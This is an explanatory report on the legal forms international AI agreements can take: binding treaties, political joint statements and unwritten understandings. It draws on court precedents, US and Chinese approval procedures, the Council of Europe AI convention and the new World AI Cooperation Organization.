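# Written Treaties and Informal Understandings as Forms for International AI Agreements

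## Background: the forms an agreement between states can take

In an international agreement on AI safety, governments exchange commitments about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, will develop and use artificial intelligence. Some commitments limit how AI is used. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November 2026 US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Other commitments oblige governments to warn each other. Two months earlier, the same leaders had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The most demanding proposals would hold back a dangerous system altogether.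 *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines one of these, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert), pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

A government could do any of this by itself, but a country that pauses alone loses its lead, and someone else still builds the dangerous system slightly later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise puts the American lead in the most advanced models at months, not years. Trump gave a similar reason in September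 2026, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Incident reporting raises a milder form of the problem, because a government that discloses its accidents while its rival stays quiet gives away information without getting any in return.

Game theorists have a standard model for this, the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple version with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's score by 1, but a country that builds alone can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, both score 0. If only one builds, it scores 1 and the other scores −2. If both build, each scores −1. Whatever the other does, a country scores 1 more by building, so both build,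 although both would have preferred that neither did. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the model to AI that matches people across most tasks. In RAND's summary, each country may push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

The essay's title states its objection, and the essay proposes the stag hunt as an alternative. In that game, each side still prefers to defect if the other defects, but prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates. Which game the AI race resembles probably depends on how dangerous both governments think winning would be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include shared catastrophic risks and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

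An informal understanding might be enough in a stag hunt, where each government mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone changes nothing, because each government still gains by breaking it. Under the test in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first side to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

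### Three forms

A treaty is an agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is an example. A joint statement is a text that several governments adopt together as a political commitment, a promise they do not intend to be legally binding. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted one on AI risks, the Bletchley Declaration, in 2023. An unwritten understanding is a shared expectation about conduct with no jointly adopted text, though each government may publish its own account of it. The Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions, reached in Shenzhen, China, is an example.

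An agreement's title does not reliably show whether it is a treaty. According to the treaty glossary of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while states called the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment a "declaration" to signal that they were only stating aspirations. An agreement's status depends on the parties' intention, which can be hard to establish.

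States disagree about whether the word "agreement" can refer to a non-binding text. Forteau's *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2024), written for the UN's International Law Commission, records that Austria wanted to reserve the word for binding texts and that the United Kingdom preferred "instruments" or "arrangements" for non-binding ones. Argentina pointed out that several treaties use "arrangements" for binding instruments, so that term is ambiguous too. In ordinary speech, and in most writing about AI, "agreement" covers all three forms.

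### What "written" and "informal" run together

Agreements between states differ in whether they have legal force, whether they have a shared text, how exact their terms are, whether the public can see them, and whether anyone is assigned to check compliance or settle disputes. Negotiators can decide each of these separately, so putting an agreement in writing does not by itself make it legally binding. The common contrast between written and informal agreements mixes these questions.

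Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer the best-known way of separating some of them. They place agreements on three scales. Obligation means that a commitment legally binds the parties, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to their behaviour under it. Precision means that the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation means that the parties have given an outsider, such as a court, some power to interpret the rules, implement them, settle disputes or, in some cases, add new rules. Scoring each scale as high or low yields eight combinations, and the article gives real examples of all of them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three scales. The US-Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise but delegated little. The spheres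 of influence of the Cold War, which were imprecise and largely tacit, come near the bottom.

Compliance is deliberately excluded from the scales. If the definition of a legalised agreement included compliance, nobody could ask whether legal form makes states more likely to comply, which is one of the most important questions about AI agreements.

*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legality, substance and structure. Substance is how much the agreement requires states to change their policies. Some agreements require deep changes, and others only confirm what states were already doing. Structure is the arrangements for monitoring the parties and dealing with violations. Raustiala treats substance and structure as matters of degree, but holds that an agreement is either legally binding or not, citing David Hume's view that half-obligations,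 however natural in common life, are "perfect absurdities" in law. Abbott and colleagues, by contrast, grade obligation from weak to strong.

On this point Raustiala's division seems more useful for AI, because a government must decide either to take a text to its legislature as a treaty or not to. The substance of an agreement should also be considered, since the three scales exclude it by design. An agreement with no legal force can require far more than a binding treaty. For example, two leaders could agree over dinner to stop training their largest models, while a signed treaty could commit two countries only to what they already do.

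Precision varies independently of legal force. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a binding treaty, yet Abbott and colleagues describe most of its substantive commitments as general, even hortatory. The exact rules came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. In the 1988 Basel Accord, which had no legal force, bank supervisors from the leading economies set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8 percent. Similarly, an AI treaty could oblige its parties to take "appropriate measures", while a non-binding statement could name a specific number of training operations. Raustiala leaves precision out of the main framework because exact rules are not always better, and because their importance depends on who reviews them. The meaning of a vague standard depends on whether a body has the power to fill it in later or each party interprets it alone.

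An agreement can be legally binding without giving any court the power to rule on disputes. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, found that about half of a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series had provisions for resolving disputes. The share was less than a third among environmental agreements and about twice as high among human rights agreements. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states so often choose non-binding agreements, or leave out monitoring and dispute provisions, when each of these choices makes their own promises less credible.

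Whether an agreement is public is also separate from whether it is written. The secret protocol to the German-Soviet pact of 1939 was signed but kept from the public, whereas officials described the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on television within days. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body. WIPO traces this rule to Woodrow Wilson's call for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". States do not have to register or publish political commitments.

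### Binding or not, written or not

Agreements can take four forms if we consider only whether they are legally binding and whether they are written. "Written" here means the parties share a text. Two governments' separate accounts of a conversation don't count, but an exchange of letters can if the letters together record one agreement.

| | Shared text | No shared text |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | The Norwegian foreign minister's oral promise to Denmark over Greenland, 1919 |
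| **Not legally binding** | The Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe, 1975 | The Trump-Xi understanding on humans in military AI decisions, 2026 |

The top right cell covers unwritten agreements that are legally binding, which are rare. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules about treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement but leaves open that unwritten ones may have legal force. WIPO gives the example of a promise from one foreign minister to another. In a famous case from 1919, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish envoy that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1933 that his reply bound Norway, though lawyers still argue about whether it was an agreement or a one-sided promise. A leader can therefore bind a country orally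 in principle, but nothing in Bessent's account of Shenzhen suggests that either president meant to.

### From signature to withdrawal

Treaties come with a procedure that the other forms lack. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, between the United States and Russia, is a useful example because Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had each already announced deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Those announcements were close to parallel restraint, in which each side chooses to limit itself and expects, but does not formally require, the other to do the same. According to a White House fact sheet that Raustiala cites, the treaty "codifies the deep reductions" the two men had announced. The treaty mostly changed the legal status of the cuts.

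Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty on 24 May 2002. When a treaty still needs ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms. According to WIPO, signing does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Some treaties, mostly those between two parties on routine matters, bind on signature without ratification.

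Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts being bound, usually after domestic approval. The US Senate gave its consent on 6 March 2003 and the Russian Duma followed on 14 May, almost a year after the signing. Both votes were domestic approvals. Ratification itself is an act towards the other party, and in a two-party treaty the governments usually perform it by exchanging documents. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

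A treaty begins to bind the states that have accepted it when it enters into force. The 2002 treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003, when the parties exchanged ratifications. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of ratifications first, and some also require ratification by particular kinds of state, so a treaty can have many signatures and still bind no state. If the text sets no date or condition, the treaty is presumed to enter into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound.

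A treaty's own terms normally govern how a party can withdraw. The 2002 treaty, for example, let either side leave with three months' written notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with twelve months' notice. A government can abandon a political commitment without any such procedure, and any consequences are political. Still, the practical difference between the two forms can be smaller than it looks, because a treaty with a three-month exit binds a party for only three months after it gives notice. If the American lead in AI is a matter of months, that would be a meaningful part of the race, though hardly all of it.

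Unwritten understandings can leave a record in readouts, which are each government's own published accounts of a meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that after the leaders' Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry gave its own account on 19 May. Both governments must agree on the wording of a joint statement before it is published, but each writes its own readout and can leave out any promise it would rather not have made.

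## How international law tells a treaty from a political commitment

Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is an "international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". It can be one document or several related ones. The Convention's drafters considered mentioning intention separately but decided that "governed by international law" already covered it. The phrase excludes political commitments. It also excludes contracts that two governments place under national law, such as one for the sale of a building.

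Under Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unwritten agreements keep whatever legal force they have under the rest of international law. Article 26 makes the parties to a treaty in force legally bound to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. A government that had promised by treaty to report AI incidents could not refuse because a domestic secrecy statute forbade it. Articles 26 and 27 do not apply to political commitments.

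China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The definition therefore works reasonably well for an agreement between the two countries.

The Convention gives no method for finding out what governments intended, so courts have developed one, usually in disputes where one government relied on a promise and the other denied that it was legally binding.

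### Promises without a shared text

In July 1919 the Danish envoy told Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen and hoped Norway would take the same attitude over Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen promised this orally and made a note of the conversation. In 1931 Norway proclaimed sovereignty over part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark went to the Permanent Court of International Justice. The court held that the promise bound Norway because a foreign minister, speaking for his government, had answered a foreign diplomat's request on a matter within his responsibilities. Norway therefore could not contest Danish sovereignty or occupy the territory.

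Forty years later the International Court of Justice went further, in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Australia and New Zealand had sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and several ministers said publicly that the tests planned for that year would be the last above ground. The Court held that these statements bound France, although nobody had accepted them or offered anything in return, because France had intended to bind itself. The judges inferred this intention from the content of the statements and from the fact that a head of state had addressed them to the whole world. They also warned that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read narrowly. Since France now had to stop, the Court decided there was nothing left to rule on.

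On this reasoning, a president who announced that no company in the country would train a model above a certain compute threshold (a limit stated as a number of training operations) might create a legal obligation without negotiating with any other country. A later judgment makes that unlikely between rivals who are already talking. In 1975, Mali's president told a news agency that Mali would accept whatever a mediation commission decided about its border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. In 1986, a chamber of the Court found that the remark created no obligation, because the two countries could have made a formal, reciprocal agreement in the normal way. France could hardly have signed an agreement with the entire world, but the United States and China can sign one with each other, so a court would probably treat their separate announcements of restraint as statements of policy, which would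 not bind them.

### Four disputed texts

Once there is a shared text, the argument is usually about its wording. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint communiqué to the press. It recorded their decision that the International Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece then brought the case alone and argued that the communiqué gave the Court jurisdiction.

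The Court agreed in 1978 that a communiqué can be a treaty. To decide whether this one was, the judges looked at its terms and the circumstances in which the prime ministers had drawn it up. Before the meeting, Turkey had said it was willing in principle to go to court, but only after the two governments had negotiated a special agreement defining the question. Their officials were still discussing such an agreement after the meeting. The judges concluded that the prime ministers had not committed to letting either country sue on its own.

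Bahrain lost a similar argument in 1994. In December 1990 its foreign minister had signed minutes of a meeting in Doha with his Qatari and Saudi counterparts. The minutes gave Saudi Arabia until the following May to mediate a territorial dispute between Bahrain and Qatar, after which the parties could take it to the International Court. Qatar did so. Bahrain's foreign minister said that he had never meant to make a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to conclude a treaty on territory without legislation. The Court found that the minutes created rights and obligations because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, rather than merely summarising a discussion. Having signed such a text, the minister could not later say that he had meant only to record a political understanding.

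In 2009 ministers from Somalia and Kenya signed a two-page memorandum of understanding. Each country agreed not to object when the other submitted its claims to an expert UN commission on the outer limits of the continental shelf. When Somalia later sued Kenya over their sea boundary, Kenya argued that the memorandum committed both countries to settle it by another method. Somalia answered that the memorandum had no force because its parliament had rejected it. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that the memorandum was a treaty, because it recorded points of agreement in writing and included a clause bringing it into force on signature, and because Somalia had waited about five years before objecting to its registration with the UN. The Court still rejected Kenya's argument, because it found that the memorandum did not commit the two countries to another method of settlement.

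In 2002, China and the ten members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, signed a Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea. It looked more like a treaty than the Greek-Turkish communiqué did, with a preamble, the signatures of senior officials and verbs such as "undertake". The Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea in 2013. China refused to take part, but argued in a published position paper that the Declaration obliged both countries to settle their disputes by negotiation alone.

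In its 2015 award on jurisdiction, the tribunal rejected China's argument that the Declaration legally barred the case, because it found that the Declaration was a political document. Much of the text restated existing obligations or anticipated a later code of conduct. During the negotiations, Chinese officials had also described the planned text as political, not legal.

### Intention against wording

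The International Court has described its task differently from case to case. In 1978 it looked above all at the text and the circumstances, and in 1994 it declined to consider what the two foreign ministers had privately intended. In 2018, when Bolivia claimed that Chile had promised to negotiate access to the Pacific, the Court focused on intention. It said that if the text does not expressly settle whether the parties meant to be bound, an objective examination of all the evidence may do so. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, traces a movement from the focus on text and circumstances to the focus on intention. Between the two was a period, including the Somali case, when the Court announced no general method.

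The two tests conflicted in a 2004 case before the European Union's top court. France argued that guidelines agreed between the European Commission and the United States were binding, and that their content should decide the matter. The Commission said only intention counted. The court sided with the Commission and determined the parties' intention from the text of the guidelines.

In practice, the tests rely on much the same documents. They give different results when a government says afterwards that it meant something other than what it signed. The ruling against Bahrain is probably still good law on that point, since Forteau reads it as excluding only intentions that a government expresses after the text exists. He also finds that courts start with no presumption either way and treat no single feature as decisive.

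A recent dispute between Rwanda and the United Kingdom shows how uncertain the result can be. In 2022 the two governments agreed to send asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda under a memorandum that expressly had no legal force. In December 2023, after the UK Supreme Court ruled the removals unlawful, they put the policy into a treaty. Under a related finance agreement, Britain owed Rwanda £50 million in April 2025 and another £50 million in April 2026. A new British government abandoned the policy in July 2024 and asked Rwanda to forgo the money.

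The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) describes the negotiations using e-mails, WhatsApp messages and internal notes of a phone call between ministers. Britain's first draft had a paragraph stating that the note was not binding under any law. Rwanda's redraft left the paragraph out, and it was not restored. In the final exchange, in November 2024, Britain proposed that its note and Rwanda's reply would "place on record the understanding of our two Governments". Rwanda answered that "the proposed arrangements are acceptable". Three months later, on the day Britain announced measures against Rwanda over the war in eastern Congo, Rwanda declared the arrangements rescinded.

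All three arbitrators agreed that the two notes did not by themselves prove an intention to be bound, but two of them found proof in the surrounding circumstances. Rwanda, for example, had written in its own record of the phone call that the note would be "legally binding for both parties" once Rwanda approved it. The exchange had therefore amended the finance agreement, and Britain did not owe the £50 million due in 2025. Britain had written the non-binding clause, but the clause's deletion ended up helping Britain.

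In his *Dissenting and Separate Opinion*, Abdel Wahab (2026) argued that the majority confused Rwanda's political willingness to make a deal with its legal consent to one. He wanted clear and convincing evidence of consent. He also found the majority's reasoning circular because it treated Rwanda's attempt to rescind the notes as proof that they were binding, then held that Rwanda could not rescind them because they were binding. His standard would give governments more room to explore a deal without accidentally concluding one, while the majority's approach protects a government that has already acted on the other's acceptance. Officials negotiating over AI should probably assume that a tribunal could take either view and may read their messages.

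### The draft conclusions of June 2026

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, is trying to reduce this uncertainty. It has provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which Fife (2026) presented on 5 June in *Non-legally binding international agreements* as chair of the committee that drafted them. The conclusions are meant as guidance and create no new rules.

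The third draft conclusion defines a non-legally binding international agreement as one that states or international organisations make in writing, and that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The drafters call those who make such an agreement "participants" because "parties" is a term from the law of treaties. The definition excludes unwritten agreements, although the commentary may refer to them by analogy, so the project does not directly cover the unwritten Trump-Xi understanding on military AI. It would cover a written memorandum between two national AI safety institutes, because the definition includes agreements made by government bodies and agencies.

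Under the International Law Commission's fourth draft conclusion, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on the participants' intention. If they have not stated it, their intention is determined case by case from the relevant indicators as a whole. The Commission has not yet settled the list of indicators, though members had already discussed candidates the year before, according to its *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2025). These included the terms used, the circumstances, later conduct, registration with the UN, and clauses on entry into force or disputes.

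The fifth concerns texts that say they are not binding. Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on the topic, had proposed that an express statement by all the parties should be "sufficient" to identify their intention. The committee changed this to "normally sufficient", because the rest of a text can contradict the statement, for instance by sending disputes to a court. Members disagreed about whether such a statement creates a presumption, but noted that leaving it out does not by itself prove what the parties intended.

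The Commission has not resolved what happens when one side thinks a text is binding and the other does not, and Fife says only that the commentary will address it. The drafters replaced "any intention" with "an intention" to make clear that the participants must share it. Switzerland has suggested that where no common intention exists, the text might count only as the least that both sides accepted, which is a political commitment. On that view, an AI agreement that the United States considered binding and China did not would bind neither. The judgment against Bahrain supports the opposite result whenever the signed text lists commitments. The two positions are compatible if the disagreement was visible during the negotiations, but a government that kept its doubts to itself would have a weak case that it was not bound.

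### Legal effects of a non-binding text

The words "as such" are there because a text without binding force can still have legal effects. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that members of the Commission found this question so delicate that they left most of it for next year. There was some support for the view that a non-binding statement can serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already made, contribute to the growth of customary law, and be a step towards a later treaty. If the statement repeats an existing legal duty, that duty still binds the states through its original source.

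A mostly non-binding text might contain one binding clause. Santalova cites two codes of conduct on maritime crime that state that they are non-binding except for a single provision, which covers mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code and consultations in the Jeddah Amendment. Forteau wrote that a binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty, but has promised to address such exceptions in the commentary. Governments could do the same for AI by combining broad political principles with one legal duty to consult after an accident.

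Estoppel is more controversial. Under this doctrine, a state that has led another to rely on its position may lose the right to reverse it. After deciding that the Rwandan notes were not a treaty, Abdel Wahab had to consider estoppel. He looked for a clear and consistent representation by Rwanda, reliance on it by Britain, and resulting harm, and still concluded that the £50 million was due. A country that halted a training run in reliance on another's assurance might have a better claim, because it could show a real loss, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction.

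A non-binding text can also have consequences under national law. The UK's 2022 memorandum with Rwanda created no international obligations, but British judges still had to decide whether ministers could lawfully rely on its assurances when sending people there.

### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose two governments want to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The three versions below set out the same conduct and the same time limit.

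| Status | Text |
|---|---|
| **Binding** | Each Party shall notify the other of any serious AI incident within 72 hours of discovering it. This Agreement shall enter into force on signature. |
| **Non-binding** | Each participant intends to notify the other of any serious AI incident within 72 hours of discovering it. This memorandum is not legally binding under international law. It will come into operation on signature. |
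| **Unclear** | The two sides agreed that each will notify the other of any serious AI incident within 72 hours of discovering it. This understanding takes effect today. |

The binding version uses the standard treaty terms "Party", "shall", "Agreement" and "enter into force". None of them is conclusive, but a clause on entry into force weighed heavily in the Somali case, and nothing in the text indicates that it is non-binding. If one government concealed an incident, the other could claim a breach of international law and demand reparation or suspend some of its own obligations in proportionate response. The clause itself gives no court jurisdiction over such a claim.

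The second sentence of the non-binding version is the main reason it is non-binding. Without that sentence, "participant", "intends" and "come into operation" would still suggest a political commitment, but the question would be open to argument. Changing "intends to" to "shall" while keeping the sentence would probably leave the clause non-binding, though carelessly drafted. Adding a sentence that sent disputes to binding arbitration would contradict it, and the Commission wrote "normally" to allow for contradictions of this kind.

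Almost every word of the unclear version can be read as binding or non-binding. The South China Sea tribunal gave "agreed" little weight in joint statements whose other terms were political and aspirational, even though the word looks like a commitment. "Will" can express a promise or a plan. "Takes effect" is also ambiguous. Britain and Rwanda wrote "come into effect" in their 2022 notes on payments under the non-binding memorandum, and Britain used almost the same wording in the 2024 note that two arbitrators held binding.

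The clause's wording does not settle whether it is legally binding, so that would depend on the circumstances in which it was made. If two leaders released the clause to the press after a summit, unsigned, while their officials went on negotiating a fuller agreement, it would resemble the Greek-Turkish communiqué. If their foreign ministers signed it as minutes of a meeting, the Bahraini precedent would apply, and neither minister could easily call it a political understanding later. If an earlier draft had included the sentence about legal status and one side had struck it out, a tribunal might draw the same conclusion as the majority in the Rwandan case. One sentence stating whether the clause is binding would avoid nearly all of this uncertainty, but governments sometimes leave it out because they cannot agree on what it should say.

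### Approval in Washington and Beijing

A clause's legal status also affects who has to approve it at home. Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. But American law uses "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. Presidents conclude most binding international agreements as executive agreements, without that vote, by relying on an earlier treaty, an act of Congress, or their own constitutional powers. These agreements are also treaties under the Vienna Convention, and they bind the country just as firmly abroad.

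An American president could perhaps adopt the binding version of the incident clause as an executive agreement if it covered only information the government already held. If compliance required forcing private companies to report accidents, the president would need a statute that allowed it, and might have to ask Congress for one. The non-binding version needs no vote in Congress, but forcing companies to report would still require legal authority.

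The American law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway measured how often governments take this easier route. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), they built two databases that together hold more than three thousand non-binding agreements between the United States and foreign counterparts. Some are joint statements and communiqués, and others are more formal documents that look much like treaties. They conclude that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both Senate-approved treaties and executive agreements, and include many of the most consequential American deals of recent years. The true number is probably higher, because the executive branch had not collected these agreements centrally.

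The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the text of binding international agreements that had not gone through the Senate. Congress extended this duty to some non-binding instruments in an amendment that took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report these instruments monthly and, in general, publish them. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the leaders of the congressional foreign affairs committees ask for it in writing.

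A written US-Chinese memorandum on AI incidents would very likely qualify. But the amendment exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, an exemption that could cover some of the most sensitive AI commitments. An understanding with no shared text probably falls outside the amendment too, since there is no instrument to report. The Act requires officials to write down and report oral agreements only if they are binding.

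China's rules also sort agreements by importance. Under its 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and "important agreements". These include political treaties, treaties on territory, and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The president then ratifies them accordingly. Some less important agreements need only the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, and ministries can conclude routine ones and file them with the State Council. A binding agreement to exchange incident reports might take either simpler route, while a treaty to halt the training of advanced models would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

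China's 1990 law applies to treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature, so it does not cover political commitments. The US Senate's treaty power does not cover them either. But an American president has a stronger domestic reason than a Chinese leader to keep an AI agreement non-binding, because the president cannot count on 67 senators to approve a treaty, while a Chinese leader who wants one can expect the Standing Committee to approve it.

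## Binding treaties on AI: signed, blocked and proposed

By December 2026, governments had signed two multilateral treaties devoted to AI. One applies human rights law to AI systems, and the other sets up an AI organisation in Shanghai. Neither appears to limit how powerful a system a country can build. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without starting to negotiate a treaty. The only drafts that would stop anyone from training a dangerous model come from researchers, and no government has adopted them.

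### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2019 it appointed a committee to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes the committee's study, which compared two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would set concrete obligations and give rights to individuals, while a framework convention would state broad principles and leave each country to decide how to apply them. The committee thought that detailed obligations might be premature, that governments would accept a framework more readily, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Governments chose the framework and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

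Many of the obligations in the convention that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal, such as protecting privacy or ensuring accountability for the harm AI systems do. A few duties are more specific. People must be able to complain to an authority about AI systems that may significantly affect their human rights. Governments must have measures for identifying and reducing risks, including testing systems before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

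According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention, the word "maintain" means that a party can meet its obligations with laws it already has, and its measures can include guidance with no legal force. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. A country with good existing laws could therefore ratify the convention and comply fully without changing anything.

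In Stoyanova's reading, negotiators lowered the level of protection over successive drafts. But she argues that abstract obligations need not be weak, because the convention requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, which courts can make more precise over time. That seems a fair defence for Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can rule against governments and could draw on the convention in doing so. It is less convincing for Japan or Canada, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

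The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the explanatory report. The Dutch government's treaty database lists three declarations on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl). Norway and the EU chose to apply the main chapters, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

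Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, used interviews to reconstruct how this choice got into the text. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, since Congress had not given the Biden administration the power to regulate private developers more widely. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, which prevailed, but the Commission secured the requirement that each party declare its approach.

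The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously called the convention's separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention in full to companies. The loophole is very large for AI safety because private companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

**National security.** A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The United States had most companies removed from the convention's full obligations, but Hoxtell reports that it argued for covering national security, partly because countries such as China would then be unable to join without accepting limits on their security services. The European side kept national security out because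 EU governments had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act and the Commission had no mandate to include it in a treaty.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is less noticed but matters more for advanced AI. A company could train a model far more capable than anything on the market, and the convention would probably not apply until the company released the model or ran such tests. Once a system is available, it must in principle comply with the convention, including in how its developers designed it. This rule is reasonable for a biased hiring tool but poor for a system whose main danger might arise before release.

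One duty still applies to research despite the exemption. Parties must exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research. This is the closest the convention comes to requiring governments to report AI incidents, but it sets no deadline, does not define an incident, and lets each government decide what is appropriate.

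Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss how it is working and can recommend interpretations. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must give an independent domestic body the power to oversee compliance. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. Neither can take the other to court under the convention. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation.

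**Status.** The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which is listed separately, so the three will presumably come from the fifteen other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification. If all four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, more than seven years after the first committee began its work.

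The United States has also signed, but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The EU had accepted a weaker rule on companies largely to attract countries such as the United States, so it may have made this concession without gaining US membership. The EU itself lost little, since the AI Act already binds companies there. Citizens of other countries lost more, because their governments can now join without regulating companies by law.

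Because the convention is legally binding, a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for non-compliance, and it must report on what it has done. For the EU, ratification also makes the AI Act slightly harder to weaken, because the EU has named the Act as its means of complying. But parties can amend their declarations at any time and can leave the convention with little more than three months' notice.

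### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The founders did not include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or any EU member. Neither China nor any of the six countries Stan names has signed the Council of Europe's convention.

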